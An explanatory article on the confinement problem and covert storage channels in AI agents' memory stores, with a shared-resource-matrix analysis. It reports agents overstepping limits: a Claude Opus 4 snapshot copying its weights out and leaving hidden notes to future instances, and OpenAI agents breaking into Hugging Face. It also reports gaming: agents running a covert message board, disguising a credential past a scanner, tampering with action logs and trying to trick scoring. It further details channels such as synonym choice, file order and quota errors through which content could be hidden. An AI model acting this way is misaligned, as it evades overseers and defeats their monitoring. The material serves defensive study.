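# The confinement problem and covert storage channels for AI agents with external memory

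## What is the confinement problem, and which of its rules does an agent with memory break?

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to let a program work on confidential data while making sure that it cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem and set out its first rules. The note dealt with shared computers, on which many people's programs ran under one operating system.

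His first rule is that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. Many AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, break this rule by design. They write notes, files or database entries during one run and read them back in a later run, because otherwise they would start every job from nothing. The person who runs such an agent can usually read its notes, but may still miss information if the agent can put it in a note, or in the way it stores the note, in a form that a later reader can recover.

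### Customer, service and owner

Lampson begins with two programs, a customer and a service. The customer calls the service to do some work on the customer's data. The service has a different owner and may be proprietary. For example, a firm might rent a tax program and use it to process the firm's accounts.

Ordinary access control stops the service from accessing data that the customer has not granted, but the service can still do harm with the data it has been granted, either by doing the job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. If the job is done badly, the customer can use the wrong output as evidence when claiming restitution. A leak generally leaves no evidence, so the customer needs a safeguard that prevents it.

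Lampson wanted a way to confine any program. He accepted that some programs that run well unconfined would fail under confinement, but no program, however it was written, should be able to leak information while confined. Such a guarantee does not depend on estimating how likely the program is to misbehave.

He then listed the leaks he could think of, starting from 0:

0. The service has memory. It collects the data, waits until its owner calls it, and hands them over.
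1. The service writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory.
2. The service creates a temporary file, which a working program must be free to do, and gives its owner access. The owner checks for the file at intervals and reads it before the service finishes.
3. The service sends a message to a process that its owner controls.
4. The service encodes the data in its bill, of which the owner must get a copy. A strict form for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting it to zero takes more.
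5. The service signals through the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once.
6. The service varies its load on the machine, and a program running at the same time measures the effect.

In leak 5, the service sends data without writing anything into a file. The leak works if the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A program can then find out whether a file is already open by trying to open it for writing, so "open" and "not open" can stand for 1 and 0. The service and the receiving program use three such files, which Lampson called data, sendclock and receiveclock. The service opens the data file to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0, then opens sendclock to show that the bit is ready. The receiver detects this, checks whether the data file is open, and opens receiveclock to show that it has read the bit. The service then closes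 sendclock, the receiver closes receiveclock, and both are ready for the next bit. The service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write.

Leak 6 is noisier because other programs also slow the machine. A suitable code still gets the message through reliably, but more slowly, as long as the effect on the machine is not zero.

Lampson sorted the channels into three classes. Storage channels are storage that the operating system maintains, which the service can write and an unconfined program can read, at once or later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is meant to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, as Lampson used the term, are things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the system. By his count, every leak except the bill and the system load uses storage, so the file-lock trick is also a storage channel. Leak 0 fits this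 scheme a little less neatly, because it has its own rule and his summary lists the program with memory separately from the misuse of storage.

### The rules

The first rule, memorylessness, is that a confined program must not preserve information within itself from one call to another. This looked easy in 1973. A procedure in the programming language ALGOL satisfies the rule if it has no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls, and refers to no global variables, which exist outside the procedure. Lampson took the rule for granted and based the others on it.

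Total isolation, the simplest of these, requires that a confined program make no calls on any other program. This is sufficient but, as he said, quite impractical. Even a request to open a file is a call on the operating system, and leak 5 uses only such requests. Leak 6 uses the calls that happen implicitly whenever the system moves memory to disk or divides up processor time.

The next rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs again, but any that the customer does not trust must also be confined. Trusting a program here means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. To justify that trust, someone has to find and close every path through which the system could carry information. Lampson thought the number of paths was surprisingly large but finite. He also doubted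 that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

He thinks a storage channel is fairly easy to close once someone has found it. For the file locks, the system can copy the file as soon as another program tries to write to it. The confined program keeps reading the copy, and the other program can write without any sign that the file was being read.

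Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller must be able to determine everything the confined program puts into them. The customer would therefore write the bill, which Lampson admitted sounds absurd. But the service can refuse the job, and industrial buyers already work this way with purchase orders, computing the price from the vendor's published terms.

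Blocking a covert channel requires one more rule, which he called enforcement. The customer can specify how much load the service should put on the machine, but the operating system has to make the actual load match, for instance by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk accesses. This can be inefficient. If the customer will accept some leakage, a more efficient alternative is to bound the channel's capacity, the largest amount of information it can carry reliably.

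### What an agent is, and where it keeps its notes

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as a database query or an instruction to write a file. It carries out the commands and adds the results to the model's input for the next step.

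People use the word "memory" for several parts of this arrangement, and Lin (2026) separates three in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data and do not change while the model is in use. The context is the text the model is currently working on, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. It has a maximum length, and whatever drops out of it is gone. External memory is everything the product keeps outside the model and selectively copies back into the context. Lin notes that when engineers call a model "stateless", they mean only that its weights stay fixed during use.

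A session is one run of an agent, from an empty context to its end. Long jobs do not fit into one session, and VentureBeat quoted Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." The remedy is a store, meaning any external memory that an agent writes to and that a later session or another reader reads. A store can be a scratchpad, a directory of files, a database, or a vector index, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that software can find passages of similar meaning. Each item in a store is an entry.

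According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the programming agent Claude Code carries knowledge across sessions in two kinds of file: instructions that people write, and notes that Claude writes itself based on corrections and preferences. Developers who build their own agents can switch on a memory tool. The model then checks a memory directory before it starts a task, saves what it learns in files, and reads them back in later conversations. Anthropic explains that the model has no direct access to the disk and instead issues requests, which the developer's application runs against storage that the developer controls. That storage may be a folder for each user or a set of database keys. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the version for ordinary users, in which memories are short files that the user can read, edit or delete.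 Anyone inspecting a store of this kind can therefore read all of its text.

The ALGOL example fits this arrangement closely. A model with fixed weights is like a procedure with no "own" variables, because it keeps nothing from one session to the next. The store is like a global variable outside the procedure, and a procedure that writes to and reads from such a variable fails the test. Giving a stateless model a store therefore restores the memory that Lampson had removed. The store does not have to be designed as a feature. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (2026) describes models with no memory module that encode information in their output and recover it when that output comes back as input.

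### The nightly note

Suppose a company runs an agent every night. Each session starts with an empty context, into which the company's software loads a confidential customer file and the note from the night before. At the end of the session, the agent writes a note of at most 500 words for the next session on what it has finished and what is still open. A monitor, which is a person or program that can block or rewrite entries, reads every note before it enters the store.

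The company operates the agent. It supplies the data and wants to keep them confined, so it corresponds to the customer program of 1973. (The people in the customer file are the company's own clients and are not part of this comparison.) The agent corresponds to the service, and the receiver corresponds to the service's owner. The receiver is whoever recovers hidden content: the next night's session, another agent with access to the store, or an outside party. Hidden content is information in an entry, or in the way it is stored, that the receiver can recover and the monitor does not detect. The software that carries out the agent's commands corresponds to the operating system.

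Others have already applied the confinement problem to AI. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites 2012 work by Yampolskiy that concentrated on restricting a single agent's capabilities and information flows. The note keeps the three parties and the bill but makes the service and its owner learnt agents, whose behaviour comes from training and follows no written specification.

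Leak 0 does not match the agent's case exactly, because in leak 0 the owner collects the data by calling the service himself. He cannot do this if only the company calls the nightly agent and nobody else can read its store, so the leak in its original form is closed. It reopens as soon as a later session has a way to send data out, such as permission to send e-mail. That session can leak the data from the note without ever having seen the customer file.

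The nightly note breaks the rule of memorylessness, and the company cannot restore that rule without giving up the reason for having the note. Total isolation was already broken when the agent got tools. Transitivity still makes sense, but it becomes harder to apply. A note that a later session reads works much like a delayed call, so if tonight's session needs confining, so do tomorrow's session and every other reader of the store.

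Masking also fails for the wording of the note, and this loss is probably the more serious one. The customer of 1973 could work out the bill from a price list, but the company cannot work out the note in advance, because deciding what is worth writing down is part of the agent's job. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who likewise cannot produce the bill herself and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. She can no longer guarantee confinement, but she can still put an upper limit on the leak by multiplying the estimated capacity of the channel by the number of messages. A monitor who reads each note and finds it reasonable is in the same position. The company cannot certify the agent instead because, as Schroeder de Witt points out, learnt agents generally have no complete specification to certify them against.

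Enforcement still works for everything about the file except its words. The company's software can fix the file's name, write exactly one file, and write it at the same minute every night, whatever the agent requests. For the words, the company can only limit how much information they could leak, which the 500-word limit does crudely.

### How "covert" changed its meaning

The vocabulary of Lampson's 1973 note can confuse readers of later work. Lampson distinguished storage channels from covert channels, but "covert storage channel" is now a standard term.

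The definition of a covert channel changed within about ten years. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, Kemmerer's 1983 article on a systematic way to find covert channels, distinguished them from overt channels by what carries the information. An overt channel uses an object that people normally regard as a data container, such as a file or a buffer, while a covert channel uses something else, such as a file lock, a device-busy flag, or the passing of time. Kemmerer noted in a footnote that his definition differed from the original one and included both storage and timing channels.

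The US government's evaluation criteria for secure computer systems used "covert channel" in much the same way. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels, part of *The Rainbow Books*, quotes the criteria's definitions. A covert channel lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. It is a storage channel if one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another process reads it. It is a timing channel if one process varies its use of the machine to change the response time that another observes. According to the guide, the two types do not differ in any fundamental way, but it keeps the distinction for consistency with the criteria.

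The guide gives a simple example of a storage channel. UNIX does not remove a directory that still has files in it. A process with high clearance creates or deletes a file in a directory. A process with low clearance, which may not look inside, tries to remove the directory and learns one bit from whether the attempt succeeds. UC Davis' *Lecture 21* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which two processes that may not communicate share a file system. One sends a bit by creating a file called 0 or 1 and then a second file called "send".

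Such channels can exist even when a proof about who may read which file is correct. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls that he had just proved that an experimental secure operating system satisfied a standard access-control model when its designer explained at a meeting how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota.

In the newer usage, Millen writes, the old legitimate channels, such as the bill, are examples of information hiding. Two processes that use a covert channel have no permission to communicate at all, whereas in information hiding the parties may communicate but a censor restricts the subject, so they hide the forbidden message in a permitted one. Hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary is also called steganography.

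Both situations occur in the nightly example, where the agent has permission to write to the next session and the monitor is the censor. If the note can say either "the client asked for more time" or "the client requested more time", the choice means nothing to the monitor and can stand for a 0 or a 1, as in the example of the bill. If the agent may also split its note into two files and save them in either order, the order can carry another bit, which the monitor would not find by reading every word of both files. The existence, number and order of files are covert storage channels in the later sense, because they are stored attributes that nobody meant to hold data. A defence that covers the wording may do nothing about these channels.

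Under the official definition, a channel is covert only relative to a policy. According to the guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the same flow of information can be illicit under one policy and authorized under another. A company that has never specified what its agent's notes are for therefore has no firm basis for calling anything in them illicit.

### Leaks and hidden state

So far, the information to protect has been the customer file. Suppose a client is about to default on a loan, and the agent's choice of words reveals this to someone with no right to know it. This is the original confinement problem, in which the company can label certain information as secret and must keep it from certain readers.

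An agent can also use the same choice of words to leave hidden content for its own later sessions. This content, called hidden state, need not derive from the customer file or any other labelled secret. The wording of the note could record how often the monitor has sent notes back, or how far the agent has got with a plan that it has not written down openly. The next session may be fully entitled to know all of this, so no confidential data have leaked, but the company is wrong to believe that it knows what its agent carries from night to night. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* demonstrates what such state could do with the example of a "time bomb", a behaviour that sets in only after a series of interactions has met hidden conditions, with progress recorded in the model's own outputs. Straightforward prompting or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) was enough to produce it.

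*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a different threat, in which an outsider plants instructions in an agent's memory, for instance through a crafted e-mail. The threat is different because the hidden purpose is the attacker's, and the attacker gets in through the agent.

An agent can use the same choices of synonyms and file order to leak data or to store hidden state, but a defence against leaks may not prevent hidden state. If the company gives each client a separate store and blocks any session that reads it from contacting the outside world, the customer file can't leak, but the agent can still leave itself messages. A system that labels confidential data and tracks the labels has a similar gap, because a tally of the monitor's objections doesn't come from a confidential file and may never have been labelled.

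## Have AI agents been seen hiding content in what they store?

An agent can hide a bit by choosing between two synonyms, but this does not mean that any agent has done it. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to hide something test its ability, while hiding that nobody asked for is evidence of its inclinations. Agents have also written plain language in storage that nobody had approved for the purpose, which breaks a rule about where they may write but does not hide what they write.

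There is good evidence that AI agents can hide content in what they store. Evidence that they do so unprompted is limited and comes mostly from artificial tests. The best-documented case outside such tests, at OpenAI in July 2026, mainly involved readable messages in an unapproved place.

### Hiding on instruction

In *STEGOMEMORY → Agentic Memory Acts as Covert Steganographic Channels*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) instructed models to hide synthetic secrets in text to be stored in an agent's memory. Later sessions recovered some of the secrets, and the largest loss occurred when the entries were written. Because the secrets were invented and the models were following instructions, the result does not show that anyone could exploit a deployed system this way. The "time bomb" in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* is also evidence of ability rather than spontaneous behavior, because researchers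 produced it by prompting or fine-tuning.

Models have not always been good at hiding content. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 document describing the model and its safety tests, reports that testers told the model to carry out a harmless request while subtly doing something harmful. It generally managed both tasks, but a monitor could easily see the harmful one. A forum post titled *NEST* reports that the older model GPT-4o failed at a demanding form of hidden message passing.

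The later paper of the same name, *NEST* (2026), tests whether models can hide reasoning in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-5.2 refused an instruction to hide something while also following it. This is not a test of memory, because a chain of thought reaches a later session only if the software saves it. Still, a monitor should not treat a written refusal as proof that the surrounding text contains nothing hidden.

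Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to the model's risk. According to AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic also discusses a study in which a deliberately misaligned model used external memory to evade oversight, and an audit failed to detect it. The study suggests that an audit can miss this kind of strategy, but it can't show what an ordinary model would do unprompted, because this model was made to be misaligned. AI Safety Turkey describes the study only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the model disguised its entries or just kept them where the auditors did not look.

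AI Safety Turkey also reports that a training mistake gave the code that computed rewards access to the chain of thought in roughly 8% of reinforcement learning cases, where a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have affected opaque reasoning and the ability to keep secrets, but is unsure by how much. The concern is that a model can learn to leave anything that lowers its reward out of its visible reasoning.

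### The notes that Claude Opus 4 left

The 2025 system card also reports hidden notes. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation, to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage. Apollo found cases of the snapshot trying to write self-propagating worms, fabricating legal documents and leaving "hidden notes to future instances of itself", all to thwart its developers. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but it saw so much scheming and deception across its tests that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

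Anthropic does not say how many hidden notes there were or reproduce any of them. Their wording may have been disguised, or they may have been readable files stored where the developers were unlikely to look. A more thorough search would find the readable files but might not detect disguised wording.

It is also debatable whether the notes were unprompted. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". None used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The snapshot also strongly tended to obey harmful system prompts, and Anthropic believes this explains most, but not all, of what Apollo found.

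Anthropic adds that the scenarios had artificial elements, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", which make the absolute level of risk uncertain. It had no results from the same tests on the finished model, but its own similar scenarios led it to believe that the finished model behaved roughly like other deployed models. The notes are weak evidence of unprompted hiding, since the prompts supplied a strong motive even if the method came from the snapshot itself.

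The same system card reproduces another note to later instances, this one in ordinary English that anyone who opened the file could understand. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic admits stretches plausibility, Claude Opus 4 found evidence that it was about to be retrained for military work and copied its weights to an outside server without authorization. It then wrote a log "for future instances" giving the date, what it had done and why.

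A note can do harm only if a later session acts on it, and Anthropic tested this too, in another fictional scenario. Anthropic told the model in the system prompt that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers and that a file recorded its earlier efforts. The model read the file and followed the instructions in it without questioning whether it should continue. Anthropic describes this as too much deference to a user, here a past instance of the model, and says that the behaviour is still largely present in the finished model. If the nightly agent behaved the same way, the next session might follow a harmful instruction simply because it appeared in the previous night's note.

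### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program by using one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, as it does in most of its training and testing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets.

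Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They aimed to trick the program that scored their work, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how that program worked.

The practice had begun during training in May, in a service that supplied the agents with software packages. On 8 May, an agent left a file there as a by-product of trying to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent that needed a file wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents in training wrote notes into shared infrastructure "often as a form of external memory", or to test a system. Agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that others were present and that they could collaborate there.

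On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. Agents had a new board running two days later. OpenAI says these agents came from a model that was in training while the earlier board existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Emptying a store does not remove a habit the model has learned in training.

### Was anything disguised?

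Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the July board a "secret messaging board", and one agent that found it reasoned that it was "a covert mailbox among agents". The board was covert because of where the messages were stored. The notes in May were plain text in files, but in July the agents put their messages in a stored attribute that was not meant to hold them, which made the board a covert storage channel in the later sense of the term. METR's account suggests that the agent that started it chose the place because it was available. The agent had been probing the service for other reasons, discovered that it could write there, and hours later realised it could use this to ask for help.

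The messages were terse but readable. In the first, an agent wrote that a certain bug had "no consumer" and asked for ideas. METR thought this would be hard to understand without more context, yet other agents often understood such messages immediately. METR suggests the agents may have shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A human monitor could therefore have missed part of the meaning even though the agents had not tried to hide it.

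The files are harder to judge. The agents split them into fragments, apparently to fit them into short entries. These fragments made up most of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries and look like random characters to a reader. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, mostly compressed archives, but it ran or inspected far fewer, so its work cannot establish what every file contained.

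Agents did disguise things elsewhere. When an automated scanner was rejecting files that contained a stolen credential, one agent reasoned that it needed to obscure the credential to get the file through. This fits the definition of hidden content, with the scanner as the monitor, and no one had told the agent to do it. Other agents gave malicious changes to Hugging Face's code bland, dishonest descriptions that seemed chosen to avoid attention. Agents also tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the tampering METR found was limited to small tests.

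The scanner case shows that an agent can think of disguising stored content without being asked, at least when a check blocks its next step. It doesn't show a plan to hide messages from human readers. METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely, and only weakly, about evading people. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

METR acknowledges that these findings have limits. Its staff could not read about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that these agents misled it, or that there were stronger cases of agents evading humans.

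How the data were selected matters even more for hidden content. Most of the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR came from a search for the board's location together with a prefix that the agents put on their messages. The same storage area held about 18.8 million entries without the prefix. Working with an OpenAI researcher, METR used a random sample to judge what kind of entries these were and concluded that they did not look like intentional communication. This is good evidence against a second readable board in the same place, but much weaker evidence against disguised messages, because a well-disguised message would not look like communication either.

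OpenAI did not respond early, even though the messages were readable. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board around 26 May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced the activity to an improvised board, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance at the time. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. A better detector of hidden messages would not have fixed this, because the failure was in following up on what people could see.

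The incident also took place without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's software and system prompt could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. The experiment did not measure whether agents hid content in storage.

### How common is it in ordinary use?

None of these tests or investigations shows how often agents hide content unprompted in ordinary use, where a finished model with a normal system prompt saves notes about real work. The closest evidence is OpenAI's review of one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. But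 OpenAI counted unauthorized communication whether or not it was disguised, and found the cases by reviewing chains of thought, which works best when agents reason openly about what they are doing.

Measuring how often agents hide content in ordinary use would be difficult. Mukhopadhyay and Nair knew which secret each model was supposed to hide and how, so they could check whether it came out intact. Nobody knows whether a company's real store contains hidden content. As with any attempt at detection, a search that finds nothing may mean that the notes are clean or that the agent used a method the search did not cover.

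A developer could fill some of the gaps by repeating Apollo's tests on a finished model with an ordinary system prompt, counting the notes it leaves for later sessions and publishing examples. Readers could then see whether "hidden" meant disguised wording or a file in an unexpected place. The count might miss notes that the testers didn't recognise, but it would give a first estimate of how often a model leaves such notes without being told to pursue a goal at any cost.

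## Where in a memory store can information be hidden, and how are those places found?

Counting or blocking hidden notes requires knowing where to look. Computer security has a procedure for this, covert-channel analysis, which the US government required for its higher classes of secure system. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the guide from *The Rainbow Books* that supplied the official definitions, explains how to carry it out.

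The analyst examines what each operation can read and change, and can therefore find a channel that nobody has used yet. In an agent's memory store, this procedure reveals channels in file names, sizes and error messages, but not a second meaning hidden in the wording of a note.

### When an attribute becomes a channel

Kemmerer's 1983 article gives four conditions for a storage channel. The sender and the receiver must both have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, such as the name of a file. The sender must be able to change the attribute, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. They must also be able to coordinate their timing, so that the receiver looks after the sender sets the attribute and before anything else changes it.

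If any of these conditions fails, there is no channel. In Lampson's file-lock example, two of the three files served only to synchronize the programs. The nightly agent needs no such synchronization, because each session ends before the next begins. That leaves the designer two practical defences, which are to prevent the agent from changing the attribute or to prevent the receiver from observing it.

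### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer finds these attributes with a table called the shared resource matrix, which has a row for each attribute and a column for each operation (Gligor swaps the rows and columns). The analyst enters R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. An attribute with both letters in its row is a possible channel, because one program could change it and another could detect the change.

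Some operations reveal an attribute without reading it directly. The analyst then adds these to the table in a step called transitive closure. If one operation reads attribute A and then changes attribute B, an operation that reads B can learn something about A, so the analyst marks it as an indirect reader of A. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear.

To see how this works, suppose the company lets its nightly agent keep many notes and gives it five operations on the store:

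- Write saves a new entry under a name that the agent chooses. It refuses if the name is taken or the store is full. It also reads the text to update the search index, and adds the entry's size to the total that counts towards the quota.
- List returns the names of the entries in the order the agent saved them, with the time of each. It leaves out their sizes.
- Search returns the names of matching entries, best match first.
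- Delete removes an entry and subtracts its size from the total, or reports that no such entry exists.
- Summarise returns a summary of the text of all entries, taken in saved order, and stores nothing.

In the table below, "existence" means whether the store has an entry under a given name, and "quota error" means whether the store is too full to accept a write. A small r marks an indirect reading that the closure step added.

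| Attribute | Write | List | Search | Delete | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | R, M | r | r | r, M | R |
| File name | M | R | R | M | – |
| Existence | R, M | R | R | R, M | R |
| Order | M | R | – | M | R |
| Timestamp | M | R | – | M | – |
| Size | R, M | r | r | R, M | r |
| Quota error | R, M | r | r | r, M | r |
| Search ranking | M | – | R | M | – |

Every row contains an M and some form of R, so the analyst has to look at all eight attributes. A quick inspection would probably miss the ten small r's.

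The r for size under list is an example. A session that can only list names can learn something about sizes, even though the designer left them out of the listing, perhaps to conceal them. The sizes of the existing entries determine whether the store is full and therefore whether the next write succeeds, and the listing shows whether the new entry is there.

Search can also leak information about a note's text indirectly. A designer might let an agent search notes it isn't allowed to open, because search returns only their names. But the ranking depends on the text, so the agent can learn about a note's contents from where its name appears in the results.

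### Which rows can the designer remove?

Lampson's rule of enforcement closes the channels in four rows of the table. If the company's software saves one entry per session at a fixed minute and names it after the date, and the agent can't delete entries, then file name, existence, order and timestamp no longer depend on the agent.

If the monitor blocks a note and nothing replaces it, later sessions can see that a date is missing. An agent could create this gap deliberately by writing something the monitor is sure to reject. Blocking is therefore an operation that reads an entry's text and changes its existence, so it needs a column in the matrix.

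The order of entries in a memory store can affect how a reader behaves, even when nobody is sending a message and the reader and writer have not agreed on a code. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study called MemForm in which consolidating the same valid memories in a different order could change the system's later behaviour.

Size and the quota error need to be treated together, because the quota error still reveals sizes that are hidden in the listing. Gligor describes a similar channel in the allocation of computer memory, which disappears if the system allocates the space in advance or divides it between security levels. The company could reserve the same amount of space for every session, whatever earlier sessions have used. It could also pad notes to a standard length. Gligor warns that changes of this kind can reduce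 functionality or speed, and here they would waste space and put a hard limit on long notes.

Search ranking is harder to remove because a useful search must depend on the text. Returning the matches in date order hides their ranking but still reveals which notes matched. A company with few notes could skip search and load the most recent ones. The text would then be the only place left to hide information, and the company can't hold the text constant or conceal it without making the notes useless.

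### What the matrix misses

The analyst next decides which marked rows matter. In Kemmerer's scheme, as Gligor presents it, each candidate channel gets one of four labels: L if a legal channel already exists between the two processes, N if the channel can't carry useful information, S if the sender and receiver are the same process, and P if it is a potential covert channel. The analyst then looks for a realistic way to use the P channels.

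The text of the note gets an L because the agent has permission to write to its next session, so the analyst looks no further. The matrix correctly shows that text passes between sessions. But it has only one row for text and cannot represent a second meaning within it, because a choice between two synonyms changes the same attribute as an honest report of the day's work.

The S label can cause a different mistake. Tonight's session and tomorrow's run the same model for the same company, so an analyst could reasonably call them the same process and dismiss every channel between them. The analysis would then miss all hidden state. To catch it, the company has to treat each session as a separate process and specify what information one session may pass to the next.

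The method also raises false alarms. Suppose the company reserves fixed space for each session but still lets the agent choose file names. The write operation still reads the text for the index and still changes which entries exist, so the closure rule marks the list operation as an indirect reader of text, even though the text no longer affects the listing. Gligor reports that such errors were common in a related technique that traces flows through program statements. One analysis of a secure operating system called SCOMP produced 68 suspicious flows, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another tool found 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

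Missing entries are a more serious problem, and Gligor tested how many an analyst might overlook. He used only the reference manuals to build a matrix for three variables in the file system of Xenix, a version of UNIX, then compared it with an automated analysis of the source code. The manual-based matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations it did include, more than half of the R and M entries came only from the code.

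Reading the code takes much more work. Doing it by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Most analysts worked from formal specifications instead, but these often omit the code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring, whose variables can still serve as channels. Unless the specification is formally linked to the code, Gligor writes, any guarantee that the analyst has found every storage channel in the code is "questionable at best". These results support Lampson's doubt that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a moderately complex system.

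A store with five operations is much smaller than an operating system, so a company that writes its own storage code has a better chance of listing the store's channels. But the list covers only what the analyst thought to include. OpenAI's agents put their July message board in a service that supplied software packages, and an analyst drawing up a matrix for agent memory would have had little reason to include a row for that service. If an agent can run shell commands, the matrix also needs a column for every command it can run.

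### The matrix and a real memory tool

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a store much like the one in the example. When the model views a directory, the tool returns the names and sizes of the files, so the model can read sizes directly. If the model tries to create a file under a name already in use, the recommended response is an error, which reveals that a file with that name exists. A rename command can change a file's name without changing its text. Developers can make their code return different responses, so they can apply most of the fixes above.

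A matrix could easily omit some details in the documentation. The recommended directory listing goes only two levels deep and excludes files whose names start with a dot, so a monitor should read the underlying storage instead of relying on the listing. The tool can also display images, which a text-only monitor would not check.

Anthropic also advises developers to delete memory files that have not been accessed for a long time. This saves space and limits how long sensitive data remain, but it adds another attribute, the time of last access. Opening a file updates this time, which then determines whether the file is deleted. A session with read-only permission could therefore affect which files a later session finds. The time of last access needs its own row, with an M under the read operation.

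Information can also remain in stored summaries. In the worked example, the summarise operation returned its result without saving it. If it had saved the summary as a new entry, text from a note could have survived there after the agent or the company deleted the note. Lin and colleagues list summaries, search indexes, conversation logs and audit records among the places where such traces remain.

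The LinEra system records which sources each summary could have drawn on and makes the summary unreadable if any of them is deleted. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the system summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. These figures count all memories that could have depended on the deleted text, including any it didn't actually influence. They show how quickly the number of possible paths from source to summary grows when each summary draws on a long stretch of text.

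### What a monitor can read

Memory stores differ greatly in how much a monitor can inspect, and plain text is the easiest to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agents keep their memories as files, which customers can export. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and customers can restore earlier versions, so a monitor can examine how a note has changed as well as its current text. Customers can also redact content from the history, so a company that wants to investigate later should restrict who can redact it.

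Agents also save code and procedures, sometimes called skills. Lin and colleagues point out that a fact and a skill can both be text, although a system may compile the skill from several earlier runs and load it later as a procedure. A monitor can read a saved skill but must also work out what the skill will do when the agent uses it. Testing helps, but only for the inputs the monitor tries.

In a vector index, the monitor normally reads the text of each entry, but nobody can tell by looking at the accompanying numbers whether they hide information. If the company's software computes those numbers from the approved text, a monitor can recompute them and compare. This check would reveal numbers that do not match the text, but it would not detect a second meaning in the text itself.

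Cached activations are much less readable. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, and a system can save them to avoid processing the same text again. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, note that such caches have no independent interface for looking up or updating their contents. The model uses them only as part of its own computation, so a monitor can't read one like a note.

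A monitor that reads only the text from which the system made the cache may miss information hidden in the cache itself. Lin and colleagues describe a study called R²ECAP in which a model sometimes made different decisions depending on whether it reused a cache or recomputed it from the same visible text. The reused cache carried information from the context in which the system had built it. The study shows that two stores with identical text can affect a later reader differently, though it does not show an agent deliberately hiding anything. A company can avoid this problem by discarding the cache after each session and recomputing it from the text that the monitor approved, but this requires extra processing.

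### Summaries that only the provider can read

When a conversation nears the model's maximum context length, the software can replace the older part with a shorter version. Providers call this compaction. It usually happens within one session, but the shortened version becomes an entry in the memory store if the developer saves it and gives it to a later session.

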